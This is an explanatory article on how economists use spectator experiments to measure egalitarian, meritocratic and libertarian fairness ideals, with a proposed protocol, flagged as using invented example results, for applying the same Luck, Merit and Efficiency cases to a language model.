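# Measuring which fairness ideal a language model applies when it divides money between other people

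## The three fairness ideals and the spectator's task

Economists study what people regard as a fair division of money by asking a person, called a spectator, to decide how money is divided between two others. For example, two strangers have each finished the same small job on an online labour platform, but one has received 6 dollars for it and the other nothing. The spectator learns how the gap arose and may move any whole number of dollars from the first worker to the second, or none. The decision doesn't affect the spectator's own pay. A researcher can put the same decision to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by describing the two workers and asking for a division.

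The 6-dollar case comes from *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, in which Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden put it to Americans and Norwegians. In a pair such as (4,2), the first number is the final income of the worker who started with the 6 dollars, and the second is the final income of the worker who started with nothing. Some spectators learn that a lottery decided which worker got the money, while others learn that the worker who got it had performed better.

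### What each ideal implies

A fairness ideal is a rule for which division is fair, given how the earnings arose. Write *m* for the fair share of the total that goes to the worker who started with nothing. The three ideals in this literature differ only in the value of *m*:

- **Egalitarian:** *m* is one half, whatever caused the gap.
- **Meritocratic:** *m* is one half if luck caused the gap, and less than one half if performance did.
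- **Libertarian:** *m* is zero in both cases, because the initial earnings are already fair.

For the two workers with 6 dollars between them, that gives:

| Ideal | A lottery decided | Performance decided |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (3,3) | (3,3) |
| Meritocratic | (3,3) | (4,2), (5,1) or (6,0) |
| Libertarian | (6,0) | (6,0) |

The meritocratic entry on the right is deliberately loose. Suppose the better worker completed 20 items and the other 10. A spectator who wants pay in proportion to output picks (4,2), while one who thinks the better worker won fairly picks (6,0). Both count as meritocratic, since both accept a gap that came from performance and would, if consistent, remove one that came from a lottery. The table also shows that one answer rarely identifies a spectator's ideal, since (3,3) after a lottery fits two of the ideals, and so does (6,0) after a contest of performance.

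### The labels are narrower than the philosophies

All three names are borrowed, and "libertarian" fits least well. In a footnote, Almås and colleagues agree with a referee that their libertarian is someone who finds the existing distribution of earnings fair, but they defend the label as close to the libertarian position on redistribution in society. Libertarian philosophers mostly judge how a distribution came about rather than the distribution itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they ask whether the process respected people's rights to their persons and possessions. The best-known version, Robert Nozick's, consists of principles for acquiring things, transferring them and correcting past violations of the first two. A follower of Nozick would want to know who owned the 6 dollars and what the workers had agreed to. Some libertarians also favour a form of redistribution.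 Vallentyne (2006), in *Libertarianism*, describes left-libertarians as holding that unappropriated natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian manner, so that those who claim them may owe the others a payment.

The meaning of "libertarian" has also shifted within economics. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues define the libertarian solution as giving each person exactly what he or she produced. The later definition also covers lottery winnings, which the winner did not produce, so it is a different rule, though the two agree in many cases.

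"Egalitarian" has the opposite problem, because philosophers use it for much more than equal dollars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, egalitarians disagree over what people should have equal amounts of (such as resources, opportunities or welfare) and over how far choice and responsibility should affect a person's share. Luck egalitarians, a prominent group, object to inequality that reflects differences in luck. Many of them would split the lottery money equally but accept a gap that came from effort, which puts them in the meritocratic row of the table. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues call that position liberal egalitarianism.

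Performance may itself depend on luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* points out that effort may be inseparable from talent, and most people would call talent a matter of luck. A spectator who accepts this may split the money equally even after a performance contest, and an economist would then classify that spectator as an egalitarian. The labels are best read as names for patterns of choice in a small problem about two workers. A spectator who shows the libertarian pattern, for example, need not have any view about the minimal state.

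### Why the decider should have nothing to gain

Alternatively, one of the two workers could divide the money. Economists call this a dictator game and have run many experiments with it. The worker who decides is a stakeholder, so the choice mixes a view of fairness with a desire for money, and the two are hard to separate.

Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2010), in *Just Luck*, give a simple model of the mixture. Let *X* be the total, *F* the amount the stakeholder considers his or her own fair income, γ the weight on income and β the weight on fairness. The stakeholder gains γ from each extra unit of money and suffers a loss that grows with the square of the distance from *F*. The best amount to keep, if it lies within the total, is

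*y* = *F* + (γ/β)*X*.

When *X* = 6, an egalitarian has *F* = 3 and, if γ/β is one half, keeps 3 + 3 = 6 dollars. A libertarian who earned the 6 dollars has *F* = 6 and also keeps all of it, so the two make the same choice despite holding opposite ideals. For a spectator, the income term drops out and the choice matches the fairness view, *y* = *F*, where *y* is now the amount that one of the two workers gets.

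This confusion is severe in practice. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues had 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school invest money at randomly assigned high or low rates of return, then propose how to divide the joint proceeds with a partner. Seventy-five of them offered their partner less than any of the three ideals implies. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that 43.5 percent of the group were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians, but they could not tell which ideal each student held.

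### Konow's experiment

The spectator method goes back to an experiment in Konow's *Fair Shares* (2000) with 360 students at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles. Each student in one room was paired anonymously with a student in another, and both earned money for a joint account by folding letters and stuffing them into envelopes. In some sessions, a student in a third room divided the account between the two partners for a fixed fee of 5 dollars, on top of the 3 dollars that everyone received for showing up. Konow called this student a benevolent dictator, but the current term is spectator. In other sessions, one of the two partners divided the account.

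Konow varied the reason for the gap in earnings. In one version, every letter earned 50 cents and the workers had five minutes to produce as many as they could, so a gap reflected output. In the other, everyone finished ten letters, but the pay per letter was set arbitrarily between 25 and 75 cents, which the deciders knew from the instructions. Konow's hypothesis, the accountability principle, was that people deserve money in proportion to what they can influence and should neither gain nor lose from what they cannot. If a worker produced *x* of a pair's *T* letters, the fair amount is *x*/*T* times the money in the account. For example, if the workers produced 12 and 8 letters and the account holds 10 dollars, the fair amounts are 6 and 4 dollars. When only the pay rates differ, the fair division is equal because both workers produced the same number of letters.

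Spectators came close to this. Where pay rates differed, 87.5 percent of them divided the money exactly equally. Where output differed, the workers in the first room had produced 49.1 percent of the letters on average and received 49.4 percent of the money. That match is weak evidence, because a spectator who always split equally would also have come close. Better evidence is that for each extra percentage point of a pair's letters a worker produced, the worker received about 0.91 percentage points more of the money, whereas equal splitting would have produced no increase.

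Deciders with a stake, by contrast, took more than their fair share. When output was unequal, they had earned 51.6 percent of the money on average but took 64.4 percent. When pay rates were arbitrary, their fair share was half, but they took 59.2 percent.

Konow then asked the deciders from the second of these groups to act as spectators for a new pair, in which one worker had the decider's higher pay rate and the other had the partner's lower one. Those who had taken an unfair share for themselves (73.2 percent on average) gave 59.1 percent to the worker in their former position, though they no longer had anything to gain. Konow interprets this as self-deception, in which a stake can change what people believe is fair as well as what they do. One of them wrote afterwards, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason." An unbiased measurement therefore needs a decider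 who has never had a stake in a similar case.

Spectators' answers still depended on the form they saw, even though they had no money at stake. Only 45.8 percent of those who saw unequal output chose the exactly proportional division. The form showed how much money each worker's letters had brought in, so a fair spectator only had to copy the figures, and Konow suspected that spectators disliked doing something so obvious. When new spectators saw the same results on a form that gave how many letters each worker had completed but only the pair's total earnings, 79.2 percent chose the exactly proportional division.

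Each of the two original versions had only 24 spectators, all from one university. These spectators were nearly unanimous about arbitrary pay, but Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) found in *Fairness Across the World*, a study of 60 countries, that people disagree mostly about whether inequality from luck is fair.

Cappelen, Hole and colleagues raise a standing objection to using spectators. Spectators give up nothing for the ideal they endorse, so their answers may reflect little commitment and be easily swayed by wording. *Just Luck* tests this directly by comparing 78 stakeholders, who chose between safe and risky options and then divided the joint earnings of pairs they belonged to, with 41 spectators, who divided the earnings of such pairs for a fixed fee. Stakeholders split equally in only about a fifth of cases and mostly took everything in the rest, whereas an equal split was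 the spectators' most common choice. Yet after the statistical model accounted for self-interest, the estimated mix of fairness views was very similar in the two groups, and the spectators' choices were no noisier. This suggests that the objection is not serious for people, or at least for students at one business school who knew that their decisions moved real money. The result is less reassuring for language models, because a model has no income to give up in any version of the task, and unless the researcher pays actual workers according to its answer, no one else's income changes either.

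### Putting a number on a split

To compare many decisions, researchers turn each one into a single figure, the implemented inequality: the gap between the workers' final incomes divided by their total income. For the 6-dollar case:

- (6,0) gives (6 − 0)/6 = 1
- (4,2) gives (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33
- (3,3) gives (3 − 3)/6 = 0

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden note that this is equivalent to the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, for a society of two. (That is the Gini with its small-sample correction. Without the correction, two people can never score above 0.5.)

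The figure ignores direction, so (2,4) scores the same 0.33 as (4,2), although (2,4) leaves the initial winner with less than the loser. Averaging across spectators loses more information. A group's mean is 0.33 if everyone chose (4,2), but also if a third chose (6,0) and the rest chose (3,3). After a lottery, nobody in the first group fits any of the three ideals, while everybody in the second fits at least one. Identifying ideals therefore requires looking at the individual splits.

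### Prompts and draws

A language model acting as the spectator can split the money differently each time it is given the same case. A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. The researcher supplies the starting text, called the prompt, which here describes the two workers, gives the reason for the gap and asks the question. To produce an answer, the software usually picks the next token at random in proportion to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. One answer produced this way is called a draw.

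Because each step involves chance, the same model can answer the same prompt with (3,3) one time and (6,0) the next. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. When temperature is near zero, the software nearly always picks the most probable token, so the answers mostly repeat. Many recent models also write out some reasoning before they answer, and a small difference early in that reasoning can lead to a different division.

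A single draw is weak evidence of how a model divides money. Suppose that, after a lottery, a model answers (3,3) with probability 0.8 and (6,0) with probability 0.2. A researcher who asks once has a 20% chance of recording the libertarian answer. One who asks 100 times can expect about 80 equal splits, with a standard deviation of 4, and a mean implemented inequality of about 0.2. These draws only partly resemble a survey of 100 people, because they all come from one system. The 20 or so unequal splits are therefore not evidence of a libertarian minority.

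The experiment tests which of the three ideals, if any, best describes how a model divides money between other people. A model could fit none of them, for example by regularly answering (4,2) after a lottery.

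## How the luck and merit treatments reveal fairness types

An egalitarian or a meritocratic spectator could split the money equally after a lottery, so telling them apart requires a second case. Almås and colleagues showed the lottery to one group of spectators and the performance contest to another, then compared the groups to estimate how common each ideal is.

### What the workers and spectators knew

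The researchers recruited 1,334 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and promised each 2 dollars for taking part plus a chance to earn more. Every worker completed three assignments, two that involved unscrambling sentences and one that involved recognising codes. The researchers paired the workers at random for each assignment, which produced 2,001 pairs in total. Every pair started at (6,0), meaning 6 dollars for one worker and nothing for the other.

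The workers learned what would decide their earnings only after they had finished. Earnings depended on productivity for the code task and on a lottery for the other two. The workers also learned that a third person would see the outcome and could redistribute the money. They later found out how much they finally received, but never who had won.

The third persons, or spectators, were 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians from the panels of two survey firms. Both samples roughly matched the adult population in age, gender and region, but had too many graduates. In the American sample, 58 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 29 percent of the population. Each spectator made one decision about a real pair. The instructions stressed that this choice, unlike an answer to a hypothetical survey question, would determine what two people earned.

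The workers didn't know the payment rule while they worked, so a spectator had no reason to think that those in the productivity version had tried harder. The workers also didn't know who had won, so a spectator didn't have to worry about disappointing someone who expected 6 dollars. The researchers checked the second point in a follow-up with 1,340 new spectators, telling some of them that the workers did know the lottery result. This made almost no difference to the choices.

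Spectators didn't know the workers' nationality, what the task was, or how much more the better worker had produced. In an earlier version of the paper, Almås and colleagues explain that they wanted simple instructions for a general population, and that cases where the more productive worker takes everything are interesting in themselves. Without knowing how much each worker produced, spectators couldn't calculate a proportional share, unlike those in Konow's experiment. Two people who both believe in pay proportional to output might choose (4,2) and (5,1) only because they guessed differently about the workers' output.

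### The three treatments

Chance decided which of three versions of the task a spectator saw, with about 333 spectators per version in each country.

| Treatment | What decided the earnings | Divisions on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | A lottery | (6,0), (5,1), (4,2), (3,3), (2,4), (1,5), (0,6) |
| Merit | Productivity | The same seven |
| Efficiency | A lottery | (6,0), (4,1), (2,2), (0,3) |

In the Efficiency treatment, every dollar that the spectator gives to the lottery's loser costs the winner two dollars. An equal split therefore pays each worker 2 dollars and destroys the other 2. Economists call this kind of loss an iceberg cost. Almås and colleagues did not run a fourth treatment combining productivity with a cost, because they did not expect qualitatively different results. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people mind waste more when the money would go to a worse performer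 than to an unlucky one.

The published instructions appear to contain two copying errors, which should be corrected before reuse. At the end of the Merit text, spectators read that worker A "won the lottery", which contradicts the rest of the text. The last option in the Efficiency text pays worker B 1 dollar where the design implies 3.

### A formula for the spectator's choice

Almås and colleagues describe a spectator as someone who cares about fairness and about waste. The spectator chooses *y* to make the following quantity as large as possible:

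*V* = −(β/2)(*y* − *m*)² − *c*·*y*

- *y* is the share of the workers' total income that goes to the worker who started with nothing.
- *m* is, as before, the fair share for that worker in the spectator's view.
- β is the weight that the spectator puts on fairness relative to efficiency.
- *c* is the cost of redistribution, which is zero in the Luck and Merit treatments.

The first term is a squared loss from unfairness, as in the *Just Luck* model. The second is the loss from wasted money, which grows in step with *y*. At the best choice, a slightly larger *y* would neither raise nor lower *V*, which means that −β(*y* − *m*) − *c* = 0. Rearranging gives

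*y* = *m* − *c*/β.

The spectator gives the fair share when there is no cost, less when there is one, and nothing once *c*/β reaches *m*.

Suppose a spectator considers an equal split fair (*m* = 0.5), the cost *c* is 0.4 and β is 4. The best share is then 0.5 − 0.4/4 = 0.4. If the spectator cares half as much about fairness (β = 2), the best share falls to 0.3, and at β = 0.8 it reaches zero.

The four divisions in the Efficiency treatment give the second worker a share of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so a share of 0.4 or 0.3 isn't available. Under this formula, a spectator picks the division nearest to the ideal, which is (2,2) for the one with β = 4 and (4,1) for the one with β = 2. The spectator with β = 4 dislikes waste but makes the same choice as someone who doesn't care about it. With only these four divisions, the treatment can detect only a fairly strong concern for efficiency.

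The formula also implies which spectators can respond to which treatment. The gap between what people give in Luck and in Merit equals the difference between the shares they consider fair in the two treatments, and of the three types, only meritocrats consider different shares fair. The gap between Luck and Efficiency equals *c*/β, provided that the cost doesn't change what people consider fair. Only egalitarians and meritocrats can contribute to this gap, because libertarians already give nothing in Luck and can't give less.

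### From divisions to shares of each type

The researchers estimate the fairness types from the Luck and Merit groups alone. They need four numbers:

- *A*, the share of the Merit group that splits equally
- *B*, the share of the Merit group that gives more to the more productive worker
- *C*, the share of the Luck group that gives more to the lottery winner
- *D*, the share of the Luck group that gives the winner everything

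The estimates are then:

- **Egalitarian:** *A*
- **Meritocratic:** *B* − *C*
- **Libertarian:** *D*

The subtraction is needed because *B* includes people, such as libertarians, who favour whoever came out ahead, whatever the reason. These people would also favour a lottery winner, so *C* is an estimate of how many there are. Subtracting *C* leaves those who favour the better performer but not the luckier worker.

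Whoever remains goes into a class called "other". Its size follows from the three estimates:

1 − *A* − (*B* − *C*) − *D* = (1 − *A* − *B*) + (*C* − *D*)

The first bracket on the right is the share of the Merit group that gives more to the less productive worker. The second is the share of the Luck group that lets the winner keep more than half, but not everything. Neither bracket can be negative, so the three named types never add up to more than 100 percent. But the meritocratic estimate can be negative if a larger share of spectators favours lottery winners than favours better performers.

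In the United States, 15.3 percent of the Merit group split equally and 29.4 percent of the Luck group gave the winner everything. *B* − *C* was 37.5 percent, which leaves about 17.7 percent as "other". Most of these must be people who would choose something like (4,2) or (5,1) after a lottery, because fewer than 1 percent of all spectators gave the larger amount to the worker who started with nothing.

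Such choices are not necessarily careless. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, ran a similar experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University and estimated that 44.3 percent were "other". These students took as long over their decisions as the rest and passed an attention check equally often. They commonly favoured the lottery winner somewhat and the better performer more, a pattern the researchers call weak meritocracy. Students who chose this way respond to the cause of the gap, which is central to the meritocratic ideal, but they are not classified as meritocrats because that requires an equal split after a lottery.

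### What the method assumes

Each spectator decides in only one treatment, so the same person's choices can't be compared across both, and the method can estimate only what share of the group each fairness type makes up. In the United States, roughly 37.5 percent of spectators are meritocratic, but there is no way to tell which ones.

If people are assigned to the two groups at random, the Luck group's answers give a fair estimate of what the Merit group would have done had it seen the lottery. The error in this estimate depends on the size of the groups. When Preuss and colleagues recomputed the American shares, the standard error (a measure of the uncertainty from sampling) was 2.0 percentage points for egalitarians, 3.4 for meritocrats and 4.7 for "other". The error is larger for meritocrats than for egalitarians because the meritocrat share combines two estimates that each have sampling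 error.

Comparable groups are not sufficient, because the estimates also depend on how individuals would behave across the two cases. Almås and colleagues assume that:

- someone who splits equally in Merit would also split equally in Luck;
- someone who favours the more productive worker in Merit would not favour the loser in Luck;
- someone who gives the winner everything in Luck would also give the more productive worker everything in Merit;
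- seeing one treatment or the other does not change a person's fairness ideal.

The assumptions require that nobody accepts inequality from luck while rejecting it from merit, a combination few people would defend. The MBA students faced both cases, which allows a direct check, and the assumptions held only in part. About 23 percent of the students left everything with the lottery winner, but only 15.3 percent of all students left everything with both the lottery winner and the better performer. Around 10 percent split equally after the performance contest, and 6.5 percent did so in both cases. The second assumption held much better, with only about 2 percent of students breaking it.

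Some of these mismatches may be noise, and business students are an unusual group, but the direction of the error is clear. The one-decision method counts all true libertarians, because they give the winner everything in Luck, but it also counts some people who do the same in Luck and would give less to someone who won by performing better. *D* is therefore better read as an upper limit on the libertarian share, and *A* as an upper limit on the egalitarian share.

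### What Americans and Norwegians chose

The two countries differed in all three treatments.

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented inequality, Luck | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Implemented inequality, Merit | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Implemented inequality, Efficiency | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Implemented inequality, average | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Egalitarian | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic | 37.5% | 42.5% |
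| Libertarian | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| Other | 17.7% | 8.1% |

Almås and colleagues note that the difference in average implemented inequality between Americans (0.43) and Norwegians (0.24) is very similar to the difference between the two countries' actual Gini coefficients. This is probably a coincidence, because the difference in the experiment depends on the mix of treatments and was larger in Merit than in Efficiency. The experiment does show that Americans accept more inequality than Norwegians even when both face identical cases. The difference is also wider than the political divide within either country. Norwegian conservatives implemented less inequality (0.32) than Americans who were not conservative (0.40).

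The merit effect, meaning the rise in implemented inequality when productivity replaces the lottery, was 0.195 in the United States and 0.155 in Norway. The share of equal splits fell from 53.5 to 15.3 percent among Americans and from 78.4 to 35.6 percent among Norwegians. Both changes are far too large to be due to chance. Neither the merit effect nor the estimated share of meritocrats differs reliably between the two countries, so Americans in this experiment were no more meritocratic than Norwegians. The countries differ because the United States has about twice Norway's share of libertarians and about half its share of egalitarians. People of both types ignore the cause of the gap when they divide the money.

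Graduates are overrepresented in the American sample, and reweighting it to match the population's education lowers the merit effect from 0.195 to 0.157. The effect remains clearly positive, but a comparison with a differently educated sample could be off by a few hundredths for that reason alone.

Making redistribution wasteful had almost no effect. Implemented inequality rose by 0.011 in the United States, indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.049 in Norway, at best weak evidence of an effect. The share of Americans who split equally was slightly higher with the cost (58.1 percent) than without it (53.5 percent). The researchers conclude that fairness matters much more than efficiency for how much inequality people accept. They also treat the result as evidence against the idea that spectators are utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total welfare. If each extra dollar is worth less to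 someone who has more, a utilitarian would split equally in both Luck and Merit and give less when giving destroys money, but spectators on average responded strongly to the cause of the gap and hardly at all to the waste.

The efficiency effect is nearly absent partly because the United States has many libertarians, who cannot respond to the cost, and partly because the coarse menu hides mild concerns. The task can still detect a strong concern for efficiency. Among the MBA students, the same price of two dollars for one raised implemented inequality by 0.211. In the original American data, Preuss and colleagues found a rise of 0.174 among people with household incomes above 100,000 dollars, who had the same four options as everyone else.

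How a spectator divides money between two workers is a poor guide to the spectator's politics. After the experiment, spectators rated on a ten-point scale whether society should aim to equalise incomes. In both countries, those who had implemented more inequality were more opposed to this. Almås and colleagues call the association strong, and it is statistically clear, but implemented inequality accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in the ratings.

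The estimated shares also vary a good deal between studies of the same country. Preuss and colleagues applied the same estimators to four American samples, all intended to be broadly representative:

| US sample | Smallest transfer | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research Now, 2014 (Almås and colleagues) | $1 | 15.3% | 37.5% | 29.4% | 17.7% |
| YouGov, 2016–17 | $1 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 12.8% | 9.4% |
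| Prolific, 2020–22 | $0.10 | 14.6% | 45.2% | 8.7% | 31.5% |
| New York Fed survey, 2021 | $0.50 | 8.6% | 36.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% |

The libertarian share ranges from 8.7 to 39.8 percent across samples, far more than sampling error would produce. The menu may explain part of this. When the smallest transfer is 10 cents, a spectator can make a token transfer and be classified as "other" instead of "libertarian". But the first two samples used the same menu and the same 6 dollars, and their libertarian shares still differ by more than a factor of two. Differences in recruitment, wording or timing must account for the rest. A single American figure is therefore an unreliable benchmark for another country or a language model.

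### Accepting the status quo

The libertarian estimate is the least stable and the most open to challenge. A spectator counts as libertarian for leaving the lottery winner's money alone, but someone who merely accepts things as they are would do the same. Almås and colleagues concede this about their definition, but they base the label on the principle of non-interference, which is central to libertarian theories of fairness and underlies Nozick's case for a minimal state. On their reading, a libertarian thinks people own their earnings, even if luck decided the amount and even if they don't yet know what it is. Such a person would consider any starting division between the two workers fair, so the match between "fair" and "unchanged" is part of the ideal rather than a side effect of the experiment's design.

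This is a good defence of the label for spectators who thought about it and decided that the winner should keep the money, but it doesn't show that the people who chose (6,0) had done so. The screen listed (6,0) first, alone under the words "I do not redistribute", with the other six divisions below it. Spectators who wanted to finish quickly, or who felt that the workers' pay was none of their business, would have picked it too.

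At most 29.4 percent of Americans and 13.8 percent of Norwegians can have left the lottery money alone out of inertia. Both groups saw the same options, so inertia would have to be about twice as common among Americans to explain the whole difference. The follow-up with informed workers is less helpful. Spectators behaved the same whether or not the winner knew about the 6 dollars, which could mean that they think ownership doesn't depend on knowledge or that they paid little attention. To separate a belief in ownership from a reluctance to act, a researcher has to change which division takes effect when the spectator does nothing.

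## Running the experiment on a language model

A researcher can give a language model the Luck, Merit and Efficiency cases almost unchanged. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done so, although several have had models divide other things. The following protocol is therefore a proposal, and its example results are invented.

### The prompts

The three prompts should differ only in the cause of the gap or the cost of closing it. The Luck prompt could read:

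> Two strangers, worker A and worker B, did the same job online, and each received 2 dollars for taking part. Afterwards, they learned that **a lottery** would decide their earnings for the job: 6 dollars for one and nothing for the other. They also learned that a third party would see the result and could move money between them. Neither knows the result. **The lottery picked worker A.** Worker A has therefore earned 6 dollars and worker B nothing. You are the third party. Choose what each worker receives for the job. Option 1: A gets 6, B gets 0. Option 2: A gets 5, B gets 1. Option 3: A gets 4, B gets 2. Option 4: both get 3. Option 5: A gets 2, B gets 4. Option 6: A gets 1, B gets 5. Option 7: A gets 0, B gets 6. Reply with the number of one option.

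The Merit prompt replaces the words in bold. The Efficiency prompt keeps them, adds a sentence about the cost and offers four options instead of seven.

| Treatment | What decides the earnings | Result | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | a lottery | The lottery picked worker A. | None |
| Merit | their productivity | Worker A was more productive. | None |
| Efficiency | a lottery | The lottery picked worker A. | Each dollar you add to B's pay takes two dollars from A's. |

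Almås and colleagues told their spectators that the choice would have real consequences. That would be false here unless the researcher pays actual workers, so the prompt opens with "Consider this case" instead. The rest of the prompt paraphrases the original instructions because they are on the web, and a model trained on them might reproduce text about the experiment from its training data rather than respond to the case. Paraphrasing reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

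### The choice set

The seven divisions match those in the American and Norwegian data. For the 60-country study, Almås and colleagues gave spectators a shorter menu, which in the United States was (6,0), (4.5,1.5) or (3,3). The Efficiency version was (6,0), (3.6,1.2) or (2,2). A researcher comparing a model with one of these datasets should use the same menu as that dataset.

The short menus are also better for measuring concern about waste. In both Luck and Efficiency, they offer worker B, who started with nothing, 0, 25 or 50 percent of what is paid out, so a difference between the two versions can't come from the shares on offer. On the long menus it can, because Luck offers seven shares and Efficiency only four. But the short menus never offer worker B more than half, so they can't show whether a model would sometimes give worker B the larger share.

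Giving the model a list of divisions to choose from may affect the result. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that some models behave very differently when they pick a division from a list than when they produce one themselves. A small extra batch of draws that asks for two dollar amounts, without a list, would show whether the list affects the model under study.

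### Draws and settings

Each draw should start a new conversation, with no memory of earlier ones and no instructions besides the prompt. The researcher should mix the treatments rather than finish one before starting the next, because companies sometimes change the model behind a product name, and a change halfway through would otherwise look like a treatment effect. For the same reason, the record should include the exact version identifier and the dates of the run.

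Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) provide a precedent for the settings in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They asked 12 models whether a scarce kidney should go to a patient with healthy habits, to a patient who had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs, or to whichever of the two a random choice picked. They set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's computed probabilities unchanged, and ran ten conversations per condition. Ten was enough to find tendencies common to many models, but too few to estimate the shares for one model. With 200 draws per treatment, the standard error of the meritocratic share is at most 5 percentage points, and halving that error would take 800 draws per treatment.

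Writing out reasoning before answering can change how a model divides the money, so the same model with reasoning on and off should count as two systems. Hosseini and colleagues could test seven of their 12 models both ways, which gave them 19 configurations. However, the "on" setting differs between models. They gave one Claude model a budget of 4,096 tokens for reasoning and one Gemini model 8,192, and they found no reliable way to switch reasoning off in another Gemini model. It is therefore safer to compare a single model with reasoning on and off than to compare reasoning models from different companies.

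### Refusals and unclear answers

The researcher should fix the coding rules before the first draw. A reasonable set would be:

- If the reply gives one option number, record that division.
- If it gives no number but states amounts that match one division, record that division.
- If it names several options, gives amounts that aren't on the menu, or makes the answer depend on a missing fact, record it as unclear.
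- If it declines to choose, record a refusal.
- If a technical fault cuts it off, run the draw again. No other kind of reply justifies a rerun.

If the model's explanation supports one division but its final number gives another, the researcher should record the number as the model's answer and report how often this happens.

A refusal should not be counted as a choice of (6,0), even though worker A would keep the money if nobody acted. Dropping refusals also changes the result. Suppose that 120 of 200 Merit draws favour worker A and 20 are refusals. The share favouring worker A is 60 percent of all draws and 67 percent of the answered ones. If the model had always answered, the share could have been anywhere from 60 to 70 percent, so reporting that range is more honest than picking one figure.

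The prompt includes no option to decline, because models may choose one often. In a check on five models, Hosseini and colleagues relabelled the random-choice option as "decline to choose", and the models still picked it in 59.1 percent of trials.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model gives these answers in 200 draws per treatment:

| Division | Luck | Merit |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to worker A | 10 | 136 (with the row below) |
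| More to worker A, but not everything | 20 | included above |
| Equal | 170 | 60 |
| More to worker B | 0 | 4 |

The four numbers that the estimates require are:

- *A*, equal splits in Merit: 60/200 = 0.30
- *B*, draws favouring the more productive worker in Merit: 136/200 = 0.68
- *C*, draws favouring the lottery winner in Luck: (10 + 20)/200 = 0.15
- *D*, draws giving the lottery winner everything: 10/200 = 0.05

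The model is therefore 30 percent egalitarian (*A*), 68 − 15 = 53 percent meritocratic (*B* − *C*) and 5 percent libertarian (*D*). The remaining 12 percent is "other", made up of the 2 percent of Merit draws that favoured the less productive worker and the 10 percent of Luck draws that gave the lottery winner more than half but not everything.

Because the meritocratic share is a difference between two independent proportions, their sampling variances add up:

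SE = √(0.68 × 0.32/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.042

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here is roughly 45 to 61 percent. It accounts only for random variation from sampling answers to these exact prompts.

The researcher uses the Efficiency draws as with people, by comparing their mean implemented inequality with that of the Luck draws.

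### What a share of draws means

In a survey, a meritocratic share of 53 percent means that about 53 in every 100 people hold the meritocratic ideal and would still hold it if they had seen the other case. A draw from a language model ends with the answer, and there is generally no fact about how the same draw would have divided the money in the other treatment. The assumptions that link a person's choice in Merit to the choice he or she would have made in Luck therefore do not apply to draws.

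The numbers still have a clear meaning without those assumptions. The probability that the model favours worker A rises from 15 percent when a lottery causes the gap to 68 percent when productivity does. This rise of 53 percentage points measures how strongly the model's answers respond to the cause of the gap. The 30 percent labelled egalitarian is how often the model splits the money equally after a performance contest.

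At least three things could produce such a result:

- **A mixed policy.** The model's training may have left it with two considerations, such as equal pay for the same job and reward for output, and each of them prevails in some of the draws.
- **Noise.** The model may have no stable way of dividing the money after a contest, so that small accidents early in its reasoning settle the answer.
- **Irrelevant detail.** The model may split equally whenever the prompt has one wording and favour worker A whenever it has another.

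Irrelevant detail is the easiest of these to detect. The researcher writes ten versions of the prompt that differ only in details that shouldn't matter, such as the workers' names or the order of the options, and takes 20 draws from each instead of 200 from one. If every version yields about six equal splits in Merit, these details don't explain the variation in answers. If three versions yield 20 equal splits each and the others yield none, the details explain all of it, and the 200 draws hold little more information than ten would, one from each version. If Luck behaved the same way, the standard error of the meritocratic share would be closer to 19 percentage points than to 4.

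A mixed policy is harder to distinguish from noise, because both look like random variation within a single wording. The model's written reasoning is weak evidence, since it may not be what produced the answer. It suggests a mixed policy if the draws that split the money equally consistently mention that both workers did the same job, and noise if draws give the same reasons for different divisions.

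The shares also depend on the temperature. Suppose the model replies with just a number, without reasoning, and all the Merit draws that favour worker A pick the same division, as do the 20 intermediate Luck draws and the four Merit draws that favour worker B. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each option's probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of favouring worker A in Merit becomes

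0.68²/(0.68² + 0.30² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.84,

and the corresponding figure in Luck falls from 0.15 to about 0.02. The meritocratic share rises from 53 to 82 percent although the model is the same. A type share for a model therefore means little without the temperature that produced it.

### When the answers hardly vary

Many models give nearly the same answer every time. In the kidney study, even at temperature 1, the typical model gave its most common rating in 63 to 84 percent of draws, depending on the question. Ten near-identical replies from one model are not ten independent observations, so Hosseini and colleagues based their statistical claims on the averages of the 19 configurations.

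Uniform answers also strain the estimator, which Almås and colleagues designed for a varied population. The table shows the output for five invented models that never vary:

| Luck | Merit | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | (4,2) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| (4,2) | (6,0) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| (4,2) | (4,2) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| (6,0) | (4,2) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
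| (6,0) | (3,3) | 100% | −100% | 100% | 0% |

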